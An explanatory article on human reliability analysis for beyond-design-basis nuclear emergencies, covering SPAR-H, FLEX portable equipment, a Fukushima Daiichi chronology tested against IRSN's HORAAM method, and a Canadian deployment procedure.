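# Human reliability analysis for emergency actions beyond a nuclear plant's design basis

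## How human error is estimated, and what changed after Fukushima

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying how people can fail at a task and estimating how likely they are to do so. Engineers use it where safety depends on somebody doing the right thing in time, such as starting a pump or noticing that a gauge has stuck. It usually produces a human error probability (HEP), the chance, from 0 to 1, that a defined action fails in a defined situation. An HEP of 0.01 means the analyst expects about one failure per hundred attempts under those conditions.

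Much of human reliability analysis developed in nuclear power. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory found that human error contributed significantly to more than 75 percent of the significant operating events they studied from 1992 to 1997. The National Research Council's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2014), an appendix to a US study of the Fukushima accident, cites this figure. Analysts look for errors of omission, where people fail to do something necessary, and errors of commission, where people do something that makes matters worse. They also model recovery, where someone stops an accident already under way.

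### From an error probability to the risk of an accident

Analysts usually estimate an HEP for use in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called a probabilistic safety assessment. This model combines the chances of equipment and human failures into the chance of an accident. It starts with a problem, such as the loss of the outside power supply, and follows an event tree that branches wherever a safety function either works or fails. Each branch has a fault tree, a diagram of the ways in which pumps, valves, power supplies and people could cause the function to fail. A failed human action in the model is called a human failure event, and the HEP is its probability.

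The choice of HEP can greatly change the calculated risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a type of blackout happens once in 10,000 years of reactor operation and damages the core unless staff connect a portable pump. If they fail one time in ten, this path leads to core damage once in 100,000 years. If the analyst gives the pump no credit, equivalent to an HEP of 1, the calculated frequency is once in 10,000 years, ten times higher, though nothing at the plant has changed.

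Real models have the same sensitivity. *Incorporating Flexible Mitigation Strategies into PRA Models* (2014), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, surveyed early attempts to add portable equipment to PRAs. Some modellers had not represented every component in the usual detail because they expected the HEPs, or rough substitutes for them, to dominate the total.

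An analyst can estimate the probability of a human error only after defining exactly what counts as failure. "Operators fail to connect the pump within six hours of losing power" can be given a probability, but "operators respond badly to the blackout" cannot, because nobody could check whether it had happened. According to EPRI, to define a human failure event the analyst must establish when the crew get their cues, how long they then have to act, what guidance the procedures give them, which instruments still work, and which main tasks they must complete.

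The estimated chance of error also depends on which steps count as part of the action. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide to work outside the control room during fires, defines an action broadly. It includes working out that something needs doing, deciding to do it, fetching the equipment, travelling to the spot, doing the job and checking that it worked. An analyst who counted only the hands-on part would get a lower error probability for what sounds like the same action.

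Measured error rates vary widely between tasks. *Applying HRA to FLEX* (Xing, Kichline and colleagues, 2020) lists some that Preischl and Hellmich found in maintenance work at German nuclear plants. Workers made an error about once in 490 times when operating a circuit breaker in a switchgear cabinet under normal conditions, once in 33 when connecting a cable between an external test facility and a control cabinet, and once in 7 when transporting fuel assemblies. "Restoring power" might involve either of the first two tasks, whose error rates differ by a factor of about 15.

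### How SPAR-H produces a number

Many HRA methods descend from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and colleagues developed at Sandia National Laboratories. THERP is a slow method in which an analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or choosing a switch, and looks up a failure rate for each step in a table. The analyst then adjusts the rates for the conditions, the chance that somebody catches a slip, and the way one error can make the next more likely.

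SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), which the NRC uses, is much quicker. The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do), action (doing it), or both. Diagnosis has a nominal HEP of 0.01 and action has one of 0.001. For a task that involves both, the analyst adds the two, which gives 0.011 under ordinary conditions.

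The analyst then accounts for performance-influencing factors, which are features of the situation that raise or lower the chance of error, such as training, lighting or ambiguous information. SPAR-H has eight, under the older name of performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of controls and displays, fitness for duty, and how the organisation runs its work. The analyst picks a level for each factor, and each level has a multiplier, which is 1 for ordinary conditions and less than 1 for a few good ones.

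A crew might have to connect a pump under high stress (a multiplier of 2), with little training (3) and an incomplete procedure (20). Together the multipliers come to 120, and multiplying the base error probability of 0.001 by 120 gives 0.12.

Three of the conditions are adverse, though, and for three or more the method's own report, NUREG/CR-6883, prescribes a correction. Write *p* for the nominal HEP and *C* for the product of all the multipliers. The corrected value is

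$$\text{HEP} = \frac{p\,C}{p\,(C-1)+1}$$

which here is 0.12 / 1.119, or about 0.107.

The correction is needed because plain multiplication can give a probability above 1. For a diagnosis made under extreme stress (a multiplier of 5), by people with little experience (10) and no procedure (50), multiplication gives 0.01 × 2,500 = 25. The formula gives 0.96 because it in effect multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, and even very large odds correspond to a probability below 1.

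Switching from one rule to the other can hide the effect of an added adverse condition. An action with no procedure (×50) and poorly designed controls (×10) has two adverse conditions and no correction, so its HEP is 0.5. Adding high stress ought to double the HEP, but with three adverse conditions the correction applies, and the HEP is still 0.50. This hardly matters when HEPs are small, but in a severe accident they are not small.

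Boring and Blackman (2007) noted that the main SPAR-H documents do not clearly explain where the method's multipliers came from, and set out to trace them in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Most derive from THERP, so similar answers from the two methods on the same task are weak evidence that either answer is right.

Real conditions also don't always behave like fixed multipliers. Xing and colleagues' data include a study by Prinzo and colleagues of errors in pilots' radio communication. The error rate was about 4 percent when a transmission scored 4 on an index of complexity, 30 percent at a score of 12, and more than 50 percent above 20. A method with two or three levels of complexity can only approximate this curve. The data also include a 1990 NRC study of local control stations, the panels from which staff operate equipment outside the main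 control room. In that study, the HEP was 0.02 in ideal conditions and 0.57 where the controls were poor and the work was spread over several places.

SPAR-H starts every action at an error probability of 0.001, while German maintenance workers, who were not in an emergency, got a cable connection wrong about 30 times as often. The comparison is imperfect because a recorded maintenance error may not count as a failure in a PRA. Still, 0.001 looks low as a starting value for people who have to run cables across a damaged site.

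### Blackouts and the three phases of FLEX

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down because the fuel keeps giving off heat, and most of the cooling equipment needs electricity. That power normally comes from the grid. If the grid fails, on-site diesel generators start. If both fail, the plant is in a station blackout. Its only alternating-current (AC) power is then what it can draw from its batteries, which mainly keep instruments and controls working for some hours.

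At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami put several reactors in this position at once. The event was beyond design basis, meaning it was more severe than anything the plant's designers and regulators had required the plant to withstand. In the US, the NRC then issued an order to every power-reactor licensee, *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses* (2012), and later wrote the order's requirements into its general regulations with *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). The industry responded to the order with FLEX, a set of strategies for keeping reactors cool with portable equipment.

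The order asks plants to prepare for a bleak situation. Every reactor on the site loses power at the same moment, along with normal access to the body of water that carries its heat away, and, as NEI Magazine, a trade journal, describes the assumption, nobody expects either to come back. The NRC divides the response into three phases:

1. Staff keep the fuel cool with equipment already installed in the plant.
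2. They bring out portable pumps and generators stored on the site.
3. Equipment and supplies arrive from elsewhere, enough to carry on indefinitely.

The deadlines in the first two phases can be tight. EPRI describes the plan for a representative boiling-water reactor, in which the first phase relies on a cooling pump driven by the reactor's own steam.

| Time after the blackout starts | What staff must have done |
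|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | Finished a first round of load shedding and opened up natural ventilation for the steam-driven pump's room |
| 2 hours | Finished a second round of load shedding |
| About 6 hours | Started venting the containment and connected portable pumps |
| 6.5 hours | Connected portable generators to the battery chargers |

Load shedding means switching off equipment that draws on the batteries so that they last longer. It comes first in the table because if the batteries run flat before the generators arrive, the crew lose the instruments and valves they need for the rest of the plan.

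Most FLEX actions begin only after someone decides that power will not return in time and declares an extended loss of AC power (ELAP). Xing and colleagues describe two scenarios that lead to this declaration. In the first, an external hazard disables the grid connection and both diesel generators. The second develops more slowly, without an earthquake or flood. One diesel is already out of service when the grid fails, and the other is running but may not last, and then it stops. Until then, the crew might bring out portable equipment as a precaution without declaring an ELAP. Once the second diesel stops, the plant is in a station blackout, though the crew may still hope to restart a diesel. They have about an hour and a half (on the timetable above) to decide that this won't happen in time and to finish the first round of load shedding.

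Most standard PRA methods work for FLEX. EPRI reviewed each element of PRA and found the existing ways of building event trees and fault trees generally adequate. The third phase mostly falls outside the models, because a typical PRA of events inside the plant covers only 24 hours and analysts cannot easily show that outside help would arrive by then. Modellers also have to check that there are enough people to do the work at every reactor on the site at once. The serious gaps were in reliability data for the portable equipment and, above all, in HRA. For example, there was no accepted way to estimate the chance that a truck needed to tow a pump would be away on another job when the blackout began.

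### Feasible is not the same as reliable

For some years, analysts working on the NRC's models with SPAR-H and similar methods assumed that people could not move, place or connect portable equipment. According to Xing and colleagues, they did so because procedures could describe such work only in outline. These actions received no credit in the models, so having a portable pump did not lower the estimated risk.

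This was a default, and nobody had shown that the actions would fail. It mattered because the NRC uses its own PRA model of each operating reactor to judge requests for licence changes, assess the seriousness of inspection findings, and make similar decisions. Plant owners, meanwhile, had bought the equipment and were adding it to their own PRAs. Most of the early models in EPRI's survey used screening values, which are rough figures used until somebody does a proper analysis, because the plants had not yet written detailed procedures. The regulator could therefore count a pump as certain to fail while the owner counted the same pump as likely to work, even though neither had analysed how reliably people would connect it.

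The NRC's guide to manual actions during fires distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions, a distinction that this default blurs. An action is feasible if analysis and demonstration show that people can do it within the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do it repeatedly within that time, under somewhat varying conditions, "with a high success rate", though the definition gives no figure for "high". In the guide's example, a crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not necessarily that it is reliable. That record corresponds to an HEP of about 0.67, so an action can be feasible and still fail most of the time. One successful demonstration shows only that the HEP is less than 1.

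An HEP measures an action's reliability, which is easily confused with its feasibility. In 2018 the NRC asked a panel of experts to estimate HEPs for FLEX actions. The panel assumed that the actions were feasible, because plants had already put the strategies in place and validated them, and that crews had enough time. Both assumptions were reasonable. But the preface to the published work by Xing and colleagues counts the panel's estimates, along with a later study, as evidence that the actions are feasible. The panel's estimates cannot be evidence of feasibility, because the panel assumed it in making them.

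### Following a procedure and working out a new one

In most situations that classical HRA covers, operators match alarms and readings to a procedure that someone has written in advance, then carry out its steps. The analyst can go through the same steps and ask where a person might misread, skip or delay one.

In a severe accident, operators may not be able to simply follow procedures. The National Research Council says they are likely to face several interacting faults, sensors that have failed or give poor readings, conflicting goals, and situations that the procedures do not fully cover. They then have to diagnose the problem and work out a response themselves, which analysts call knowledge-based performance. Deciding whether to believe the only working water-level gauge when it contradicts everything else is knowledge-based, whereas shedding loads from a list of breakers is procedure-following,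 even in the dark. FLEX involves both, since connecting a generator follows written steps, but a route blocked by debris or doubt about whether to declare an ELAP calls for judgement.

Analysts can use SPAR-H to estimate the probability of error in knowledge-based work. For diagnosis without a procedure, the method multiplies a base error probability of 0.01 by 50, giving 0.5. But this treats inventing a response as the same activity as following one, only fifty times more prone to error, and it is hard to see what observations could support that multiplier.

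Fukushima exposed other weaknesses in HRA. Decisions there involved the plant's emergency centre, the company's headquarters in Tokyo and the government, while HRA had concentrated on control-room and field staff. The work went on for days in dark areas with high radiation, and workers feared for their own lives and their families. The National Research Council wanted HRA to represent these decisions and conditions more realistically. It also took up a warning from Siu and colleagues that the usual screening of PRA scenarios would probably have thrown out an accident like Fukushima as too unlikely to analyse, before anyone estimated an HEP.

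One criticism in the same appendix is that HRA focuses mainly on how people fail. At Fukushima, most of the systems meant to limit the accident had no power, and recovery depended on what staff could improvise. A PRA can credit recovery actions, but only those the analyst thought of beforehand.

People outside nuclear plants may also have to act without a procedure. This can happen at handback, the moment when an automated or AI system stops acting and a person must take over a situation that somebody or something else was managing. Nuclear analysts have spent years trying to estimate how likely people in roughly that position are to make errors, and it is worth asking whether their methods also apply to handback.

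The comparison is limited because a FLEX crew has written instructions, some training, and a declaration to everyone that the emergency plan has begun, while someone who takes over from an AI system in a case nobody foresaw may have none of these. That person would then be in a position closer to that of the staff at Fukushima in 2011 than to that of the crews who have since trained with portable pumps.

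## Fukushima Daiichi and the French method checked against it

At about 15:37 on 11 March 2011, 51 minutes after the earthquake, the tsunami cut off the last AC power to units 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi. Units 1, 2 and 3 had been running and had shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. Seawater also ruined the batteries of units 1 and 2, so the control room they shared lost the direct current (DC) that normally keeps instruments and valves working in a station blackout. Unit 3 kept some of its batteries.

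Operators searched the emergency manuals by flashlight and found nothing written for this situation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later found in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that the planners of the plant's accident procedures had assumed that a unit could always get AC power, from its neighbour if necessary, and that DC power would never fail.

The Institut de Radioprotection et de Sûreté Nucléaire (IRSN), a French public institute, has studied the response to the accident twice. *Experience feedback from Fukushima towards Human Reliability Analysis* (Fauchille, Bonneville and Maguer, 2014) reports how IRSN compared the accident with its own HRA method in 2012, using the information then public. In *A Human and Organizational Factors Perspective on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, Gisquet and Older (2015) wrote a much longer chronology, for which they could draw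 on the final reports of the Japanese inquiries.

Almost everything outside the control room took longer than anyone expected. Mobile phones and the public address system did not work, and the control room for units 1 and 2 had only a landline to the site's emergency response centre. Field crews who met something unexpected had to walk back for instructions. The shift supervisor, Izawa, sent people out only in groups of two or more, for at most two hours, and planned to send a rescue party for anyone who was not back in time. Crews did much of the work in complete darkness, and later in full-face masks. The IAEA's *Aspects Related to the Human and Organizational Factors of the Accident* counts 180 aftershocks above magnitude 5 on the first day. Any large aftershock might bring another tsunami, so crews sometimes turned back before they reached their work.

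### Unit 1: a false reading, a stuck vent and one fire engine

Staff at unit 1 first needed to know whether anything was cooling the reactor. The unit had an isolation condenser, a tank of water that turns the reactor's steam back into water without a pump. Nobody on the shift had used it before that day, and according to the IAEA they had trained on a simulator of unit 3, which has no such condenser. The condenser's outer valves closed when the DC power failed, but many people in the response centre continued to believe for hours that it was working. Operators looked out of the control room's back door for steam from the condenser's vents and saw some, but it then faded.

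Workers meanwhile took batteries out of cars and buses and searched more than 10,000 pages of diagrams for the right connections. At 21:19, nearly six hours into the blackout, they got a water-level gauge working. It showed water 200 millimetres above the top of the fuel, and 550 millimetres above it at 22:00. Gisquet and Older judge the readings almost certainly false, because the core was probably melting already. At 23:50 a small generator restored the pressure gauge for the containment, the sealed vessel around the reactor. It showed 6 bar, above the specified maximum of about 5.3, which was hard to explain if water still covered the fuel.

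The containment now needed venting, which means letting out radioactive steam before the pressure damages it. Operators normally do this with switches, but without power someone had to go into the reactor building and turn valves by hand. The radiation there was an estimated 300 millisieverts (mSv) an hour, and the emergency limit for a worker was 100 mSv in total. The response centre set a maximum stay of 17 minutes.

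The IAEA's *Unit 1 Sequence of Events* gives the times. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations at 00:06 on 12 March. Staff worked out a procedure from drawings, then waited until 09:02 for confirmation that nearby residents had left. The first of three pairs of operators set out at 09:04 and opened one valve a quarter of the way, as planned. The second pair turned back at 09:32 before reaching their valve, after one of them had received 106 mSv, and the third pair never set out. Operators tried the remaining valve from the control room three times, hoping that some compressed air was left in the system. Staff then found a compressor in a subcontractor's office and used it to open a larger valve at about 14:30.

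Fauchille and colleagues put this first venting at four hours, which roughly matches the time from the first attempt from the control room to the opening of the valve. The venting took almost five and a half hours counted from the departure of the first pair, and more than fourteen counted from Yoshida's order. The NRC's fire guide defines an action broadly, which makes the longest figure the right one. An analyst who used four hours would badly overstate the chance of venting in time.

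Getting water into the reactor was just as slow. Five senior operators spent the early evening of 11 March opening valves by hand so that a diesel fire pump in the basement could send water to the core. The pump started at 20:50, but the reactor pressure was about ten times what it could overcome, so no water went in. The pump stopped permanently early on 12 March.

Fire engines were the only remaining option. The plant had fitted connections for external pumps after an earthquake at another Japanese plant in 2007, but its accident manuals did not cover pumping water into a reactor with a fire engine, and no particular team was responsible for doing it. One of the three engines on site worked, and only employees of a subcontractor, Nanmei, knew how to run it. Fauchille and colleagues report that it took five hours to drive one fire engine from near unit 5 to unit 1 because people had to clear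 the debris by hand. This is plausible given the IAEA's timeline, in which staff opened a gate for vehicles at 19:00 and first pumped water at about 04:00.

Finding the hose connection took much of the last two hours. A crew looked for it by the engine's headlights from about 02:10, could not find it, and went back for a man who had helped install the fire equipment. They then found it behind tsunami debris and pumped in 1,300 litres. Radiation rose, and Nanmei's manager withdrew the crew because their contract did not cover such work. After negotiations, staff from TEPCO, the plant's owner, took over with help from one Nanmei employee, and continuous pumping began at 05:46.

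By 15:30 that day staff had vented the containment, laid a line for seawater and connected a mobile generator to part of unit 1's electrical system. At 15:36 a hydrogen explosion in the reactor building injured five people and wrecked the hoses and the electrical connection. Seawater started to flow at 19:04, but the IAEA suspects that some of it never reached the reactor because the pipes had branches leading elsewhere.

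### Unit 2: seventy hours of cooling and then four bad ones

Nobody could tell whether unit 2's steam-driven pump was running. On the first evening, the response centre worried more about this reactor than about unit 1 and estimated that its fuel would start to be uncovered at 21:40. After 01:00, operators with flashlights and air tanks reached the pump room, which was flooded to the top of their boots. They heard a metallic noise but still could not tell whether the pump was running, and a second visit was also inconclusive. They settled the matter by comparing two pressure gauges elsewhere in the reactor building. The pressure was 6.0 megapascals at the pump's outlet and 5.6 in the reactor, so the pump had to be pushing water in. Yoshida therefore gave priority to venting unit 1.

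The pump ran for around 70 hours, far longer than anyone could have counted on, and staff used some of that time to prepare. On 13 March they wired ten car batteries to the relief valve they would need to lower the reactor's pressure, opened most of the path for venting, and laid a hose line for seawater. Unit 3 exploded at 11:01 on 14 March, damaging the hose line and disturbing a venting valve.

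At about 13:25 Yoshida concluded that unit 2's pump had stopped. Crews finished a new hose line by 14:43, but aftershocks kept driving them back to shelter, and the fire engines did not start pumping until about 16:30. By then the reactor's pressure was too high for the engines to inject water. The relief valve did not open at first. The pressure did not fall far enough until 19:03, when the nuclear fuel had been completely uncovered for 40 minutes. At 19:20 the crew discovered that the fire engines had run out of fuel, and restarting them took more than half an hour. Staff probably never managed to vent unit 2.

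### Unit 3: working instruments and a failed changeover

Unit 3's instruments still worked, which let the crew make the batteries last by switching off unneeded loads and adjusting the flow of the steam-driven pump so that it would not keep stopping and starting. When that pump failed on 12 March, after more than 20 hours, a larger steam-driven pump started automatically. By that night the larger pump was running at far lower pressure than it was designed for, the water-level gauge had lost power, and the operators had begun to distrust the pump. They planned to open a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure, then switch to a diesel fire pump.

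At 02:42 on 13 March the crew stopped the larger pump, but the relief valve then failed to open. The Japanese government's investigators suggested that the batteries had enough charge to light the valve's indicator lamp but too little to move the valve, which would explain why the crew had expected it to work. The crew could not restart either steam-driven pump. Some members of the response centre's operations team had agreed to the plan, but their leader heard of it only at 03:55, and headquarters in Tokyo got the impression that the pump had stopped automatically.

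Workers needed 120 volts to open the valve. Other plants had sent fifty 2-volt batteries, but nobody wanted to wire sixty of those in series, so workers took 12-volt batteries from cars in the car park. They opened the valve at 09:08 and were injecting fresh water by about 09:25, after more than six and a half hours without cooling. Fauchille and colleagues think an earlier warning might have let the response centre save the core.

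Fauchille and colleagues' account of the accident mostly agrees with later ones, but it contains two errors. It places the hydrogen explosions at units 1, 2 and 4, whereas the IAEA and Gisquet and Older place them at units 1, 3 and 4. Yoshida made a similar mistake during the accident. On 15 March he heard a bang, took it for an explosion at unit 2 and sent about 650 people away, but the explosion was at unit 4. Fauchille and colleagues also say that water injection at unit 1 started at 06:00. Continuous pumping did begin at about that time, but the first water was injected two hours earlier. Neither error affects their comparison much.

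### HORAAM, a decision tree for actions after core melt

IRSN uses its HORAAM method (Human and Organizational Reliability Analysis in Accident Management) in level 2 PRA, which covers an accident after the core is damaged and estimates how much radioactivity escapes. In France, a crisis organisation makes most decisions at that stage, with teams at the plant, at the headquarters of the electricity company EDF and at IRSN. They work from a severe accident management guide, which is less prescriptive than the emergency procedures that operators follow in the control room.

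HRA specialists often rely on simulator sessions in which crews follow emergency procedures. Those sessions reveal little about how distant teams exchange information and reach a decision, so HORAAM's developers started by observing exercises in crisis centres (Baumont, Ménage and colleagues, 2000, *Quantifying human and organizational factors in accident management using decision trees*). Their method covered decisions made outside the control room a decade before the National Research Council complained that the field neglected such decisions.

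From the exercises the developers picked seven factors, which they then checked and ranked by interviewing crisis experts. These are performance-influencing factors under another name. In descending order of influence they are:

| Factor | What the analyst rates | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for decision | Time needed to get and check information and decide | Short, medium, long |
| Information and measurement | Quality of readings and of the means of passing them on | Satisfactory, unsatisfactory |
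| Difficulty of the decision | How hard it is to choose correctly | Easy, medium, difficult |
| Difficulty for the operator | Procedures, experience and knowledge for the task itself | Easy, difficult |
| Surroundings | Radiation, heat, smoke, cramped spaces | Normal, difficult |
| Difficulty of the scenario | The overall state of the accident | Easy, difficult |
| Crisis organisation | Which crisis teams are involved | None, local, local and national |

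The analyst rates each item on the list in turn, and each rating determines which branch of a decision tree to follow. Each path through the tree ends in an HEP. Unlike SPAR-H, the method has no fixed multipliers. Each path can have its own HEP, so poor instruments can raise the HEP a lot when time is short and much less when the decision is easy.

The drawback is that somebody must supply a value for every branch. The levels in the table allow 432 combinations, and HORAAM has about a hundred branches, so many combinations must share one. Even so, a hundred is far more than anyone could fill by counting successes and failures in exercises. The developers considered asking experts to score each factor separately and converting the scores into probabilities, but rejected this because the factors depend on one another.

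Instead, the developers asked the experts about groups of two or three factors. Where most experts agreed that a set of three ratings would certainly lead to success, the developers gave those branches an HEP of 0.0001, the lowest in the tree. Where most agreed that failure was certain, the HEP was 1. The developers set the HEPs for the branches in between using pairs of ratings that the experts had judged favourable or unfavourable, together with the experts' scores for single factors.

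The two ends of the scale are therefore conventions. An expert who says that an action will surely succeed has not given a failure rate, and might have accepted 1 in 1,000 as readily as 1 in 10,000. If the developers had chosen 1 in 1,000 for the best branches, many of the values in between would presumably have changed too, although the experts' opinions would have been the same.

The exercises also differed from a real accident. People in a crisis exercise are in no danger, and they normally have light and telephones. Observers could see a team struggle with contradictory information, but they would have had much less chance to see how radiation or debris slows a crew that must turn a valve.

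### Seven factors against one accident

For the 2012 comparison, IRSN concentrated on the first few days after the tsunami and relied mainly on the Japanese government committee's interim report of December 2011. French reactors differ in type from those at Fukushima, but the last resort in both is to lower the pressure and inject water. The specialists listed the conditions that had most affected the work and checked whether HORAAM had a factor for each, and whether that factor was in the right place.

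They confirmed the time factor and its position at the top of the list, but "short", which had meant about an hour in normal surroundings, meant about ten hours in conditions like those at Fukushima, because even simple jobs took so long. If operators have four hours to vent a containment, for example, an analyst using the usual scale would not count the time as short and would move to a more favourable part of the tree, whereas on the stretched scale the time is short and the HEP should be much higher.

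The time factor fits the accident less well than this verdict suggests. It is defined as the time needed to reach a decision, but the specialists found that staff at units 2 and 3 ran out of time after making their decisions and before they could carry them out. The later chronologies support this. Unit 2 had cooling for 70 hours, and its staff decided early to use seawater and batteries and to vent. Once the pump stopped, they had less than four hours before the water fell to the top of the fuel, and half their preparations were wrecked. An analyst could rate the time as long, based on the 70 hours, or short, based on the four. The choice would greatly change the HEP, and the ten-hour rule does not settle it.

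Information came second in the tree, and IRSN confirmed that too. Operators at units 1 and 2 had no readings, the display system that should have given everyone the same data was down, and Yoshida put the recovery of instruments ahead of other work. He later told investigators that he regretted trusting unit 1's water-level gauge so much. But when he considered whether knowing the truth would have helped, he answered, "I think that physically, we could not have gone faster" (Travadel, 2017, *Decision-Making in Extreme Situations Following the Fukushima Daiichi Accident*). If he was right, the shortage of working pumps and power slowed the work at unit 1 more than the shortage of information did, at least on the first night. He had an obvious interest in thinking so. Still, with the road blocked, the only operational fire engine took hours to get into place, and better readings would not have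 changed that.

The factor also has only two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. This puts unit 2, where staff knew nothing, in the same class as unit 1, where they had a false reading, although the effects were quite different. Gisquet and Older point out that the response centre worried more about unit 2, where it had no information, than about unit 1, where the signs were mixed but mostly bad. So for several hours people concentrated on unit 2, the reactor that still had cooling. An analyst working in advance might even rate the information at unit 1 as satisfactory, since a gauge was working and showed a plausible number.

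IRSN kept the difficulty of the decision unchanged. Its example is Yoshida, who was responsible both for limiting the release of radioactivity and for the health of the crews, when most of the jobs that might save a reactor put those crews in danger. The control room faced the same difficulty in venting unit 1. Izawa excluded the younger operators and offered to go himself, but his colleagues refused to let him because they wanted him in charge. They had no guideline for choosing who would go, so they wrote the names of the senior operators on a whiteboard in order of age and formed pairs.

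The difficulty for the operator also remained. The example here was the fire engines. The contractor's crew withdrew, TEPCO staff could not operate the vehicles, and there was no procedure for connecting the hoses.

IRSN's specialists found that HORAAM gave too little weight to the surroundings and recommended increasing it. Events at Fukushima support that recommendation. Crews cancelled several jobs because of radiation and abandoned others when the ground shook, and after the explosion at unit 3 nobody could pump water into that reactor for five and a half hours. Fauchille and colleagues call high dose rates the first cause of failure for human actions at Fukushima, but HORAAM includes radiation in a factor ranked fifth of seven. That position is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the accident confirmed the ranking.

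The bias probably comes from the exercises and from experts whose experience came mostly from exercises. The two corrections for it may overlap. Stretching "short" from one hour to ten already allows for darkness and debris, because they make the work take longer. If IRSN also gives more weight to the surroundings, it may count the same obstacles twice. The right size for each change depends on the other, but Fauchille and colleagues give no new values for the branches.

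They decided that scenario difficulty could be dropped as a separate factor. The earthquake, tsunami, total loss of power and three melting cores made the scenario difficult, but all of that difficulty was already covered by lost readings, hard choices or dangerous surroundings. The original interviews also supported dropping it. The experts had asked for a factor to cover multiple failures, but it had little influence on the probabilities the developers worked out from those same experts' answers.

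IRSN wanted to redefine the last factor. HORAAM assumed that the French crisis organisation would be in place four hours into an accident and that its influence would then stay constant. The HEP fell slightly when the local team was available and a little further when the national one was. Fukushima had both kinds of team, but they had to deal with three reactors at once. On 13 March the crew due to lay unit 2's seawater line were busy changing the water supply at unit 3, and the line was not ready until late in the afternoon. On 14 March, with seawater running low in the pit that supplied the fire engines, staff held back unit 1's share in favour of unit 3. IRSN therefore proposed to rate whether the teams are available for the unit in question, given what they still have to do there and elsewhere. An analyst could then use HORAAM for a whole site, and the HEP for one reactor would depend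 on how work was going at the others.

Under the new definition, more help still always lowers the HEP, but events at Fukushima give some reason to doubt this. On the evening of 12 March, TEPCO's headquarters wanted seawater injection at unit 1 halted until the prime minister approved it. Yoshida privately told his staff to ignore the order, then gave it aloud for Tokyo to hear. The next morning, a TEPCO director calling from the prime minister's office told him to use up the fresh water at unit 3 before any seawater, although the seawater line was ready. The fresh water ran out at about 12:20, and it took another 52 minutes to get seawater flowing. Neither case has a branch in a tree where national involvement can only reduce the chance of failure.

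### What the comparison could test

IRSN's specialists compared factors. They did not calculate an HEP for any action at Fukushima to check against what happened, so the comparison tests only HORAAM's list of factors and their order. Even that test was easy to pass, because headings such as "difficulty of the decision" are so broad that nearly any trouble fits under one of them, and HORAAM could have failed only if something important had fitted under none.

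Fatigue is one candidate for an added factor in HORAAM. The control room crew of units 1 and 2 worked from 11 March until the evening of 13 March, and the IAEA thinks exhaustion may have made complex decisions harder. SPAR-H has a factor for fitness for duty, but HORAAM has none, and Fauchille and colleagues do not propose one.

An analyst can test the order of the factors only with cases in which some conditions are good and others bad. At units 1 and 2 almost all the conditions were bad at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Unit 3 offers a partial contrast, since its crew had instruments for the first day and kept the reactor cooled for about 35 hours, but its core had not yet melted then. HORAAM is meant for use after core melt, and much of the evidence in the comparison, including the failed changeover of pumps at unit 3, comes from before it.

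The specialists also knew the outcome of the accident. The IAEA warns in its chapter on human factors that people judge a decision by its outcome, and a factor that preceded a meltdown will tend to look important. A fairer test would be to rate each action using only what was known beforehand, set a deadline that separates success from failure, and then compare the HEPs with the results. IRSN could not have done this in 2012 without ratings made without knowledge of the accident.

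Even a well-run test of that kind would provide little evidence about the HEP values. If eight of ten comparable actions had failed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true HEP would run from about 0.44 to 0.97. That range assumes the ten attempts were independent, but the same people and the same explosions affected many of them. The HEPs at the favourable end of the tree could not realistically be tested this way, because supporting a value of 0.0001 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

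IRSN had good reason to change HORAAM after Fukushima, and the changes to the time scale and the crisis organisation look like improvements. But the comparison with Fukushima doesn't make a human error probability from the middle of the decision tree, say 0.03, any more credible.

HORAAM also leaves out some of the work that mattered most at Fukushima, because it covers actions that the severe accident guide calls for and the staff there improvised the injection by fire engine. IRSN later looked for a method to cover actions in neither the emergency procedures nor the guide, including work by field operators. *A French Experiment About CREAM*, by Fauchille and Roisin, describes IRSN's trial of the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, a general technique by Erik Hollnagel already used in many industries.

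## Adapting older methods to portable equipment

Plants that bought portable pumps and generators after Fukushima wanted to include them in their PRAs before there was an HRA method for deploying them, so analysts adapted existing methods. Two Canadian utilities, Ontario Power Generation and Bruce Power, paid for an early attempt. *Simplified Human Reliability Analysis Process for Emergency Mitigation Equipment (EME) Deployment* (MacLeod, Parry and colleagues, 2014) describes the result. Emergency mitigation equipment is the Canadian name for much the same equipment as FLEX.

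### A Canadian procedure with one starting value

The procedure covers only the deployment of equipment, from fetching it to taking it where it is needed and installing it. Analysts use ordinary HRA methods to estimate the chance that operators don't recognise the need for the equipment or operate it badly once it is installed. The procedure applies only where written instructions tell authorised control-room staff when to deploy the equipment.

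For each hazard, the analyst first checks whether the action is feasible. Qualified people must be free to do the work, the job must fit into the time available, and radios must still work if the crew depend on them. The analyst gives the action no credit if a collapsing building would wreck the equipment or block access to it, if the site has no means of clearing debris from the route, or if part of the work is beside a fire. MacLeod and colleagues also advise against crediting work in a flooded area. They assume there is no high radiation, which excludes much of the outdoor work at Fukushima.

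An action that passes these checks starts with an HEP of 0.1. MacLeod and colleagues took this from a screening value in an NRC guide to good practice. It is meant for trained people with step-by-step instructions, at least one of whom has practised the job. It also averages over cold, heat, rain, snow and darkness, because when the accident starts inside the plant, the weather outside is a matter of chance. Where the weather is itself the hazard, the analyst adjusts for it in a decision tree. For high winds the adjustments are:

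| Condition | Adjustment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The wind has left obstacles that the crew can clear | Double the affected transport and installation times | Assumption |
| The crew must work while the wind is blowing | Multiply the HEP by 2 for stress | THERP's value for skilled staff under moderately high stress |
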